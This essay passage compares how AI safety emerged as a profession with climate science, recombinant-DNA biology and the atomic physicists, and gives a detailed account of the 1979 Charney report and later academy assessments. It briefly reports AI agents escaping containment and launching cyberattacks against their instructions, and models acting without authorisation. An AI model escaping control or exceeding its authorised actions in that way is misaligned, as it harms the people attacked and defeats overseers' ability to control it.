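The profession is still small compared with the industry it studies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in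 July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and no comparable figure exists for the early decades, when the share was presumably close to zero.

### Did the profession come first?

The contrast is weaker before 1980, when it was also unclear who was responsible for studying climate change. In 1965 the president's science advisers complained that "no agency or program is concerned with the average condition of our environment". A year later, a National Academy panel added that such research had "no single natural advocate" in the government. In 1974 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called the climatic effects of energy use "everyone's problem, and therefore no one's problem", a description someone might also have applied to thinking machines.

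Scientists published only about 75 papers on climate change in 1975, and AIP doubts that anyone could have found a hundred able researchers working consistently on it. Most who studied it belonged to another field and worked on climate for only a year or so. One of the few dedicated institutes, the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, had to scramble for foundation grants after it opened in 1971. Stephen Schneider said he founded the journal *Climatic Change* in 1977 "to spite my institute director", who had warned him that interdisciplinary work would damage his career.

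Most of the growth in climate research came after governments became interested. By 2000 scientists were publishing about 7,000 climate papers a year. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* found that annual output rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010, while output across all sciences about doubled. The IPCC gave researchers from different fields a reason to meet and a deadline for their papers. A separate profession of climate scientists is therefore largely a result of the warning and the institutions that followed it.

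The size of the field does not explain the difference between the two histories either, because in both cases a small field was enough for institutions to form. In the 1980s, probably only a few hundred scientists worldwide worked full-time on the physical side of climate change. About as many people worked on AI safety in 2022, the year before Britain opened its institute.

Early climate research could, however, rely on older professions. Meteorology and oceanography supported Plass, Revelle and Bolin, who studied warming as a side project. A few hundred climate scientists could use thousands of weather stations and some of the world's fastest computers without having to justify them by pointing to global warming. They also had the WMO, which already connected them to nearly every government and became one of the IPCC's two founders. People worried about machine intelligence had no comparable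 intergovernmental agency.

AI research could have played the same supporting role, since it had money, students and tolerant patrons. But AI researchers in 1955 had only programs that proved theorems and played checkers, while oceanographers had an ocean to measure. It is therefore hard to separate the lack of a profession from the lack of anything for it to study. The number of AI safety researchers began to rise quickly only around 2020, when there were language models to experiment on, which suggests that the lack of anything to study mattered more. However, wealthy donors also gave much more in those years, and a larger gift in 1970 might have started the profession sooner.

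## Warning about the product of one's own field

AI researchers had money and students in the 1960s, but they also had a motive not to discuss the danger. Oceanographers like Keeling and Revelle did not sell oil, so they lost nothing if people burned less of it. An AI researcher who warned about intelligent machines was calling his own life's aim dangerous, along with his colleagues' work and the research the Pentagon funded. This suggests that the two histories also differ because climate scientists were free to give their warning, while AI researchers mostly kept quiet and dismissed colleagues who didn't.

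That explanation contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that insiders stay silent. Showing this requires evidence of people who thought the danger was real but did not say so publicly, because a researcher who sees no danger has no warning to withhold. The second is that people disbelieve the insiders who do speak, which is surprising because we usually trust people more when they speak against their own interest.

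### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Wiener's example in *Science* of a machine surpassing its programmer was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

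This answers people who expect machines to develop ambitions of their own, but it is a poor answer to Wiener. The bottle factory in his example has no will either, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions. Wiener expected the trouble to come from the subsidiary intentions, because a machine that works out its own steps towards a goal may choose steps that the programmer never considered.

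Samuel worked for IBM, which had a stake in whether people saw computers as a threat. Pamela McCorduck reports in her history of AI that IBM's shareholders asked why the company was paying for game-playing programs, that some customers found the machines threatening, and that salesmen began describing computers as fast morons. In 1962 Samuel gave social scientists the same reassurance in *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation*, which begins by stating that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

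But he probably meant it. About 15 years after leaving IBM, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears "largely unjustified". In the same comments he criticised Wiener for having underestimated computers in 1952. Samuel expected machines to become very capable and saw no danger in it. He disagreed with Wiener openly in print, so his case doesn't support the claim about silence.

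### McCarthy and Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a much harder time. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and it disturbed him that users confided in it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they can. He also attacked his colleagues as an "artificial intelligentsia" beholden to military research money, according to *Does It Hold Up?* in The New Republic.

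McCarthy, who had named AI, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that the review repeatedly traced his views to "new left" ideology and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. He called the second charge "bizarre and absurd". McCarthy also read him as arguing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He did expect that intelligence to be alien to ours, since a computer does not grow up as a human being.

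A founder of the field answered a critic from inside it partly by questioning his motives. This is the best early case for the second claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, Weizenbaum feared what people would do with computers in therapy, surveillance and war, and how relying on them would change people's idea of themselves, which was not Wiener's warning. Second, he had been harsh enough that colleagues could resent the book without feeling threatened by its argument.

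The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who worked with AI researchers at Stanford, sent McCarthy a calmer review. Lederberg (1976) granted that policymakers and computer scientists should be more critical of the field than its early zealots were. He also wrote that we should not trust a complex program merely because we think we designed it intelligently, a view closer to Wiener's than to Samuel's. But he worried that criticism like Weizenbaum's might "disparage the work of investigators" with modest, achievable goals.

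Weizenbaum had also quoted an internal memorandum without naming its writer, and he told McCarthy that the writer had insisted on anonymity. A note at the end of McCarthy's copy shows that McCarthy believed the writer was Edward Fredkin, also of MIT, and wrote to ask him about it. McCarthy remembered Fredkin saying instead that Weizenbaum had simply announced that he would leave the name out. If Weizenbaum was right, at least one colleague was willing to be quoted in the book only anonymously.

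Weizenbaum kept his professorship, but the scorn lasted. When he reviewed a book by McCorduck and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum in 1983, they called him "the Torquemada of computing" in a reply in The New York Review of Books. Loeb notes in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (2021) that people have often treated him as a "lone Jeremiah".

### What researchers say when someone asks them

If insiders are keeping quiet about their worries, they should sound more worried in a survey than in public. An early poll suggests that they did. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it considered the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few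 called it overwhelming.

That is a remarkable result for a field whose members published almost nothing on the subject, and it is probably the strongest evidence that researchers had worries they did not air. It doesn't prove that they were afraid, though. Most of them thought machines with human-level intelligence were decades away, and people often have an opinion about a remote problem without feeling the need to campaign about it.

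The best-known modern surveys come from the research group AI Impacts, which writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | 5%, or 10% when the question specified loss of control |

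Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites the 2022 figures as evidence that the concern is not new. The median probability given for extinction through loss of control was twice that for extinction from AI in general, which is odd because the first is only one way the second could happen. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many respondents gave a rough impression rather than a calculated estimate. The 5% median also barely moved between 2016 and 2023, while the technology changed enormously.

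More than four in five of the researchers contacted did not reply, and nobody knows whether the worried or the enthusiastic were more likely to answer. Opinions also varied widely around the median. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers show neither a hidden consensus that disaster is coming nor confidence that all is well.

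### Leaving in order to speak

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google at the age of 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He said nobody had stopped him from speaking, but he evidently did not feel free to do so while he worked there. Until recently he had also thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, so he had less to say before 2023.

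Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, is franker about himself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls "motivated reasoning". He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would fix it in time. After ChatGPT arrived, he found this too hard to keep up.

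If Bengio is typical, self-interest acted earlier than the argument implies, by shaping what researchers believed, so they were not hiding dangers they knew about. This would also explain Samuel's sincerity. It is hard to test because Bengio is recalling his own past thinking, and because ChatGPT was also new evidence that should have changed the views of someone with nothing at stake.

Companies have sometimes suppressed criticism by contract. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused and put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Such contracts could keep insiders quiet, but they don't explain why nobody answered Good's 1970 call for an association, which came half a century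 earlier.

The insider's warning seems to have carried more weight than an outsider's would have. Hinton's departure made headlines around the world because he had helped to build the technology. That same month he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November.

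### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon said their safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's view, researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

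Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, mostly aimed at OpenAI. This time, senior employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called, in a signed letter, for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development.

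These insiders do speak up, but there is still a limit to what they say under their own names. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop altogether. Those with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even when this costs it money.

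So an employee can now write on social media that AI may kill everyone, but criticism of a particular unreleased model, or of the bosses who will decide about it, still tends to reach the public anonymously. Such criticism would arguably be more useful to officials than a general warning, because they could check it and act on it.

Competition between companies may restrain insiders more than any threat to their careers. Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR when Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the consequences of falling behind push every leading company to spend too little on safety. Coxon described a kind of fatalism in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as they can.

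On 8 October, Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public. His advice has a serious drawback, because if the worried staff leave, the people who remain to make decisions will be less worried, and outsiders will have fewer people to tell them what is going on. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he runs that is trying to build safer AI. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it.

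The world does not seem to dismiss insiders who give warnings. A fortnight earlier, Bengio had told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, contrary to their instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

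### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Other scientists have warned about their own work, and their warnings quickly led to an institution. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium got out, and Berg postponed the experiment.

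In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, those that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics and those that used DNA from tumour viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. Researchers generally complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California, where the AI association's panel on long-term risks would meet in 2009, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

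Asilomar is a clear counterexample to both claims. The biologists spoke out, and others believed them because they themselves wanted to do the experiments. Some colleagues objected, including Lederberg, who feared that Asilomar's recommendations would become law.

The biologists, however, had advantages that AI researchers lacked. They asked for a pause in some experiments, whereas Wiener questioned his field's whole aim. They could name the laboratory procedures that worried them, and a single agency could enforce rules by withholding grants. Their work was almost entirely academic, but AI researchers in 1974 were mostly in universities too. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s could speak freely because most worked in public institutions, and that this had changed because so many now worked for companies. By his reasoning, AI researchers were freer to speak then than they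 are today. The lack of any particular experiment to stop explains their silence better than where they worked.

### Physicists who had built the bomb

The atomic scientists had much more to regret and worked for a less tolerant employer. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the US government that using the bomb on Japan without notice would start an arms race. In July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. The army classified it, and it seems never to have reached him.

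After Hiroshima the same people got a hearing at once. They founded a federation and a magazine, went to Washington, and helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. They did not achieve international control. The American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946 failed within a year. Scientists could also still be punished for speaking out. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

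Officials ignored the physicists in July 1945 but consulted them that autumn, after Hiroshima had shown everyone that the bomb worked. The physicists were insiders throughout, so their position cannot explain the change. Hinton and Bengio could also point to a working technology in 2023, when anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas Wiener had only a checkers program.

### The oil companies' own scientists

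Scientists at oil companies are a better comparison for AI researchers than academic climate scientists are, because they were in the same position. Their record is also unusually easy to check. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by company staff. Twelve of these documents and papers, written between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists helped produce 12 of the projections and took the remaining four from other researchers.

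Supran and his co-authors scored them in two steps.

1. They compared the warming in each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They then repeated the test with warming measured against the change in radiative forcing, so that a model did not lose marks for a wrong guess about how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If several scenarios from one graph count as a single projection, 10 of 12 passed the first test. This is how the authors arrive at a range of 63% to 83%.
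2. They gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming at all. The average was 67%. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69%.

The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade and the independent ones 0.19°C. The earliest, from 1977, predicted too much warming. Two of the study's authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work. Anyone can do so because the internal documents are in public archives.

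Exxon's managers knew about these results. A briefing with one of the projections circulated widely among them in 1982. In 1988, the year governments founded the IPCC, an internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450 ppm, although the company's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

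*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes a defence of the company, which is that its understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". Supran and colleagues found roughly the same thing, but it does not explain why executives kept telling the public something else.

Five of the 12 documents were papers that Exxon's scientists published in the open literature. The company, not its scientists, discounted the warning, but could not suppress it, because university and government scientists had reached the same numbers independently. If Exxon's staff had been the only people able to calculate the warming, the 1988 memo might have been enough to suppress the warning.

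This is the strongest support for the original argument. A warning is safer to rely on when people outside the industry can reproduce the findings behind it. Nobody in the 1960s could do this for Wiener's warning, and today outsiders can check a warning about a particular model only if the developer releases the model or lets them test it.

### Whether fear sells

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about dangerous machines because it is good for business. In their view, saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Fear may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. After Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license advanced models, the AI researcher Andrew Ng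 accused big companies of stoking fears of extinction to hold back open-source competitors.

This suspicion is reasonable for executives, but it fails as a general account of the warning. Turing and Wiener had nothing to sell. Coxon gave up his job, and Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his savings. Hubinger wrote that his employer had no plan for the problem he was in charge of, which seems unlikely to attract customers. IBM's salesmen, who had customers to reassure, took the opposite position.

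People also dismiss sceptics because of who employs them. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new technology, complains that researchers who push back, such as Yann LeCun, get called corporate stooges, and it compares their dispute to Samuel's with Wiener. If we discount Samuel's reassurance because IBM paid him and Altman's warning because OpenAI pays him, we know no more about the risk than before.

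A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. Both firms paused some training in 2026 to investigate incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. OpenAI also began training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. If a company says a technology may kill everyone but is building the next version, an official can easily conclude that the company doesn't mean it. The warnings from Exxon's scientists did not raise this doubt, because their managers denied the danger while continuing to sell oil.

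## National academy assessments of carbon dioxide, 1965 to 1983

Officials who cannot check the physics themselves, and who trust neither oil companies nor environmental campaigners, can ask a scientific academy to assess the evidence. In the United States they usually ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of elected scientists that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. Its operating arm, the National Research Council, organises the studies.

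The procedure begins when a government office asks a question, so somebody is waiting for the answer. The National Research Council then picks the authors. According to a notice at the front of its *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), it chose them for their expertise and "with regard for appropriate balance". After a separate group reviews the draft, the authors publish a single answer under the Academy's name, so officials don't have to decide which of several experts to believe. The procedure gives people who can't follow the argument a reason to accept the answer, though it doesn't make the answer correct.

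### From Johnson's advisers to JASON

The first official American review of carbon dioxide came from the White House, not the Academy. In November 1965, under Lyndon Johnson, the President's Science Advisory Committee published a long report on pollution, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by a group that Revelle led and Keeling belonged to. The group expected the air to hold about a quarter more carbon dioxide by 2000, and thought this might change the climate noticeably. As a remedy, they discussed scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of about $500 million a year, so that the Earth would absorb less sunlight, but they did not discuss burning less fuel.

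Revelle also chaired the Academy study behind the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977). His panel considered a future in which people kept burning more fossil fuel until the Earth was more than 6°C warmer. It expected the threat to make countries curb their fuel use long before then, and asked for more research. That year Frank Press, a geophysicist and President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a one-page memo. Portside's *The 1977 White House Climate Memo That Should Have Changed the World* quotes its warning of "catastrophic climate change".

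The next calculation came from JASON, a group of scientists, mostly physicists, who met every summer to advise the government, usually on defence. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) acknowledged that the specialists who had helped them knew far more about the subject than they did. They built their own simple model, which averaged the climate around each circle of latitude. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the Earth by 2.4°C on average, with 0.7°C of warming at the equator and 10 to 12°C at the poles. They expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2035 if fuel use kept growing by 4.3% a year. They acknowledged that the model handled clouds poorly and ignored the differences between the northern and southern hemispheres.

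Physicists from outside the field got roughly the climate specialists' answer with their own equations, which should have been reassuring. But climate scientists thought the model too simple and regarded the subject as their own territory, according to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010). The physicists themselves wrote that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions" against rising carbon dioxide.

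Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the study, was less patient. He and Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, briefed officials around Washington, including Press, who then asked the Academy whether the science was sound.

Nierenberg and colleagues give a different account, in which an article MacDonald wrote for the *Washington Post* caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who asked the Academy's president for guidance. The preface to the resulting report attributes the request to the director of the White House science office, who was Press. Both men may well have asked. In either version, MacDonald's persistence led to the official request, so the Academy's verdict resulted partly from the warning it later made more credible.

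The government had a practical reason to want an answer. In July 1979 Carter proposed spending $88 billion to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. According to MacDonald and colleagues, oil or gas made from coal releases 1.5 to 2 times as much carbon as ordinary oil for the same energy.

### Five days at Woods Hole

Nine scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July 1979. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the group, which included Bolin, from Stockholm. Press's office had asked for an assessment of the whole scientific basis for predicting how carbon dioxide would change the climate. A full assessment would have required the group to predict how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut down, and how much of the carbon would stay in the air.

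*Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, assesses how well anyone can project what happens to the climate if carbon dioxide rises on a known schedule. The group did not consider itself competent to predict human society, and another group had just reviewed the movement of carbon between air, land and sea, so the report largely leaves out both subjects.

The narrower question left out how fast fuel use would grow and how much harm would follow. Using other people's work, the group estimated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use grew by 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2%, and well into the twenty-second century if it did not grow. The date therefore varied by more than a century depending on the growth rate. The group could say little about harm because the models could not yet predict how the climate of a particular region would change.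 But its nine members were all experts on some part of the remaining question, and they could answer it within a week.

Verner Suomi chaired the Climate Research Board, the part of the National Research Council that oversaw the study. He wrote in the foreword that the organisers had looked beyond the Board's own members, hoping to find "unbiased viewpoints". That was nearly true, since only one man, Cecil Leith, is on both the Board's and the study's membership lists, which are printed in the report. A more useful safeguard was that neither Syukuro Manabe nor James Hansen, whose teams had built the models under review, was among the authors.

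### How five model runs became one number

The group made a rough estimate from basic physics and a better one from computer models. The rough one divides the extra heat by a number, λ, which is how many more watts per square metre the Earth gives off for each degree it warms:

warming = extra heat ÷ λ

1. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, give or take a quarter.
2. If the Earth's temperature changed and nothing else did, λ would be about 4, and the warming would be 1°C.
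3. The extra water vapour in warmer air cuts λ to about 2 and raises the warming to 2°C.
4. Warmer ground has less snow and ice to reflect sunlight. This probably cuts λ by another 0.3, to 1.7, and raises the warming to 2.4°C.

Charney and colleagues thought their value of λ might be off by 0.8 in either direction. A λ of 2.5 gives 1.6°C of warming, and a λ of 0.9 gives about 4.5°C. Raising λ by 0.8 therefore lowers their estimate by 0.8°C, while reducing it by the same amount adds about 2°C, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. This helps explain why scientists have since had such trouble ruling out high values for warming.

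The group based its better estimate on five runs of three-dimensional climate models, two of them covering only a sector of the globe. Three runs came from Manabe's team and two from Hansen's team at NASA.

| Run | Map | Seasons | Clouds can change | Warming from a doubling | How the group got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | Simplified sector | No | No | About 3°C | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | Simplified sector | No | Yes | About 3°C | Unpublished manuscript |
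| Manabe 3 | Realistic globe | Yes | No | About 2°C | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | Realistic globe | Yes | Yes | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | Realistic globe | No | Yes | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

Only one of the five results had been published. For Manabe's third run, the group had figures only for a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, so they halved the warming to estimate the effect of a doubling. They left out a British model because its programmers had fixed the sea surface temperature, which largely determined the result.

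The group looked for why Hansen's runs were warmer instead of simply averaging the results, and found two reasons. His model let storm clouds carry moisture too high, where it traps more heat, and in the run with seasons it put the edge of the snow and ice too close to the equator, which left too much to melt. Manabe's models probably erred the other way on moisture, and his two simplified ones also had too little snow and ice. The group therefore treated Manabe's lowest result, 2°C, as a lower bound and Hansen's more realistic one, 3.5°C, as an upper bound. These were also the only two runs with seasons.

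They then widened the range by judgement. They lowered the bottom by only 0.5°C, because they could find nothing that would strongly counteract the warming, and raised the top by 1°C, because they were unsure about high clouds. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) based its well-known estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide on results from two models, plus two margins of error that nobody had calculated. The report describes its bounds as "at best informed guesses", but a critic could still dispute the 1°C allowed for high clouds without disputing everything else.

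### Clouds, oceans and the sentence about waiting

Charney and colleagues trusted the radiation part of the calculation most. Several methods gave about 4 watts per square meter, and laboratory measurements supported them. An interim JASON report had put the figure at 6 to 8 watts, which the group said was too high by as much as a factor of two. JASON's final temperature estimate may therefore have matched the specialists' partly by luck.

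The group called the modelling of clouds "one of the weakest links". Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, but they are much smaller than a model's grid boxes, so modellers had to represent them with crude rules. If clouds at every height increased by 1%, the Earth would absorb about 0.9 watts per square metre less sunlight and lose about 0.5 watts less heat. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would cancel a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The group found no evidence of a cloud change large enough to cancel the rest, but it had no observations detailed enough to test the models' clouds properly.

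The oceans would delay the Earth's warming but not change its eventual size. Modellers had assumed the air would come into balance with roughly the top 70 metres of the sea within about a decade. The group thought water hundreds of metres down would also take up heat, which would make the ocean's effective heat capacity nearly ten times as large and delay the warming by decades.

A delay in warming also delays the evidence of it. By the time people could clearly see the warming, they might have added enough carbon dioxide to make much more warming unavoidable. Suomi drew the political conclusion in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." People often credit this sentence to Charney or to the whole study group. The group's nine members made the physical point about late warning but didn't mention policy.

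The Charney group's estimate has held up well. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same likely range as the group had in 1979, 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, mainly by combining new findings about clouds with evidence from recorded warming and ancient climates. The two ranges are not strictly comparable. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean at least a two-in-three chance, while the Charney group called its margin of 1.5°C a "probable error" without defining the term, which traditionally means an even chance that the true value lies within the margin. Even so, most of the narrowing has been at the bottom of the range, where the group had added the smaller margin.

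### A request for another study

*Science* covered the report in November 1979 under a headline that began "CO2 in Climate: Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", as All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2* records. At a meeting in October, members of the Climate Research Board objected that people were treating the study as the Board's official position, and complained of the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind it. Robert White, who chaired the National Research Council, had simply contacted Charney, who fitted the study in at the end of the Board's summer meeting.

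The Academy's most influential climate report was one of its most improvised, which is evidence against the idea that academy reports get their authority from careful procedure. The reputations of its nine panelists probably mattered more. Its estimate of warming also held up when others checked it. In 1982 a second Academy panel, under Joseph Smagorinsky, kept the same range.

Officials responded mainly by asking for more studies. On 5 October 1979 Press's office requested a follow-up on how far off the problem was, and said that nobody there had yet had a chance to examine the Charney report. The economist Thomas Schelling then chaired a small Academy group, which included Revelle and Smagorinsky, on the social side of the question. In the spring of 1980 the group wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

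That is close to the opposite of Suomi's sentence, although the two groups did not really disagree about the physics. The statements differ on whether people will learn enough in time to act on it, which nobody could calculate. Waiting to learn from thermometers is dangerous because the oceans delay the warming. But research on models and new sources of energy can begin before the warming appears, and Schelling's group thought such research could keep ahead of it.

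By April 1980, the month of the Senate hearing on carbon dioxide, Press had become more cautious than he was three years earlier, when he warned Carter of catastrophe. That month he read a draft report on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office. He told the council's chairman that it was "a serious disservice to the public to raise widespread concern" about something so uncertain. The government was trying to pass an energy bill at the time, and the report did not come out until January 1981, well after the bill became law.

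Congress passed the Energy Security Act in June 1980. The act set a goal of producing 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992 and ordered the Academy to make a comprehensive study of the effects of carbon dioxide emissions. Requiring the study made it easier for members of Congress who worried about carbon dioxide to vote for the synthetic fuel program.

### *Changing Climate*

William Nierenberg, the physicist who had succeeded Revelle as director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee for this study. He had also co-written the JASON report. Funding arrived slowly, and the committee did little for much of 1981. In October 1983 it published *Changing Climate*, which ran to nearly 500 pages.

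Specialists wrote separate chapters, which made the future look less alarming than earlier studies had.

- The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected slower growth in emissions, with carbon dioxide reaching 600 ppm around 2070.
- Revelle projected that the sea would rise by about 70 cm in a century, where earlier studies had estimated 144 to 217 cm. He thought that the West Antarctic ice sheet was unlikely to collapse for several hundred years.
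- Paul Waggoner saw little harm to American farming in the foreseeable future, except perhaps where farmers depend on irrigation.
- A panel under Gunter Weller could not yet find the effect of carbon dioxide in the temperature record.
- Schelling, writing on how societies might respond, stressed how different the world might be by the time the warming came.

Jesse Ausubel of the committee's staff wrote a 90-page synthesis of the chapters, which Nierenberg edited. The committee kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but considered the lower part more probable. It recommended a great deal of research but no immediate change in the fuels people used. Nierenberg described the attitude as "concern, but not panic". The committee did sound concerned in places, warning, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

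Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report that forecast 2°C of warming by around 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100. Smagorinsky, who wrote the Academy's chapter on climate models, accused the agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The Reagan administration disliked the EPA report and called it overblown, citing *Changing Climate* as proof.

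### The dispute over Nierenberg

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued, in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, that Nierenberg had turned agreed science into a case for delay. They wrote that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree that the build-up of carbon dioxide called for action. In their view, Nierenberg believed that people would adapt to whatever happened, and he shaped the synthesis to fit that belief.

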